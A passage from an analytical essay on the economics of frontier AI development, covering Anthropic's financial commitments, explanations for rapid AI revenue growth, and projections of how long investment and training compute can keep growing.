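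Anthropic still faces financial pressure to keep training new models. It owes $70 billion within a year whether or not it trains one, and it depends on new models to keep customers from moving to OpenAI. It released Claude Opus 5.5 after Amodei's essay. By mid-November, Epoch AI had also tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This doesn't prove that the companies ignored the call to slow down, because they may have trained these models before it or delayed larger ones.

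### How long revenue can support the trend

You and Bye give two possible explanations for the surge in revenue. AI coding tools may have become good enough in late 2025 to attract a large group of customers at once, as ChatGPT did in 2022. In that case, growth will slow once most of those customers have signed up. Alternatively, each improvement in AI may open up new kinds of work and bring in more customers. The fall in Anthropic's growth from 150% to 47% in a quarter fits the first explanation slightly better, but one quarter is very little evidence.

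Either way, revenue can't grow at this rate for long. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue kept growing 3.5 times a year from $105 billion, it would reach $4.5 trillion by August 2029, about 14% of today's US economy. Investment growth would become hard to sustain at about the same time. Once the leading developers have taken most of the available chips, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the world's does too, and total investment would then have to grow 2.7 times a year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI argues that the world could sustain such growth only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

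The case for continued growth is stronger in the near term. Final training runs take a small share of the leading companies' compute, revenue is growing about as fast as the cost of training, and Anthropic alone has raised enough cash to cover several years of commitments at next year's level. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop the trend before about 2028. After that, training compute will most likely grow at roughly the pace of the world's chip supply. If investment can keep rising by 70% a year, that pace is 2.5-fold a year, or about 16-fold every three years, compared with 125-fold at the present rate.
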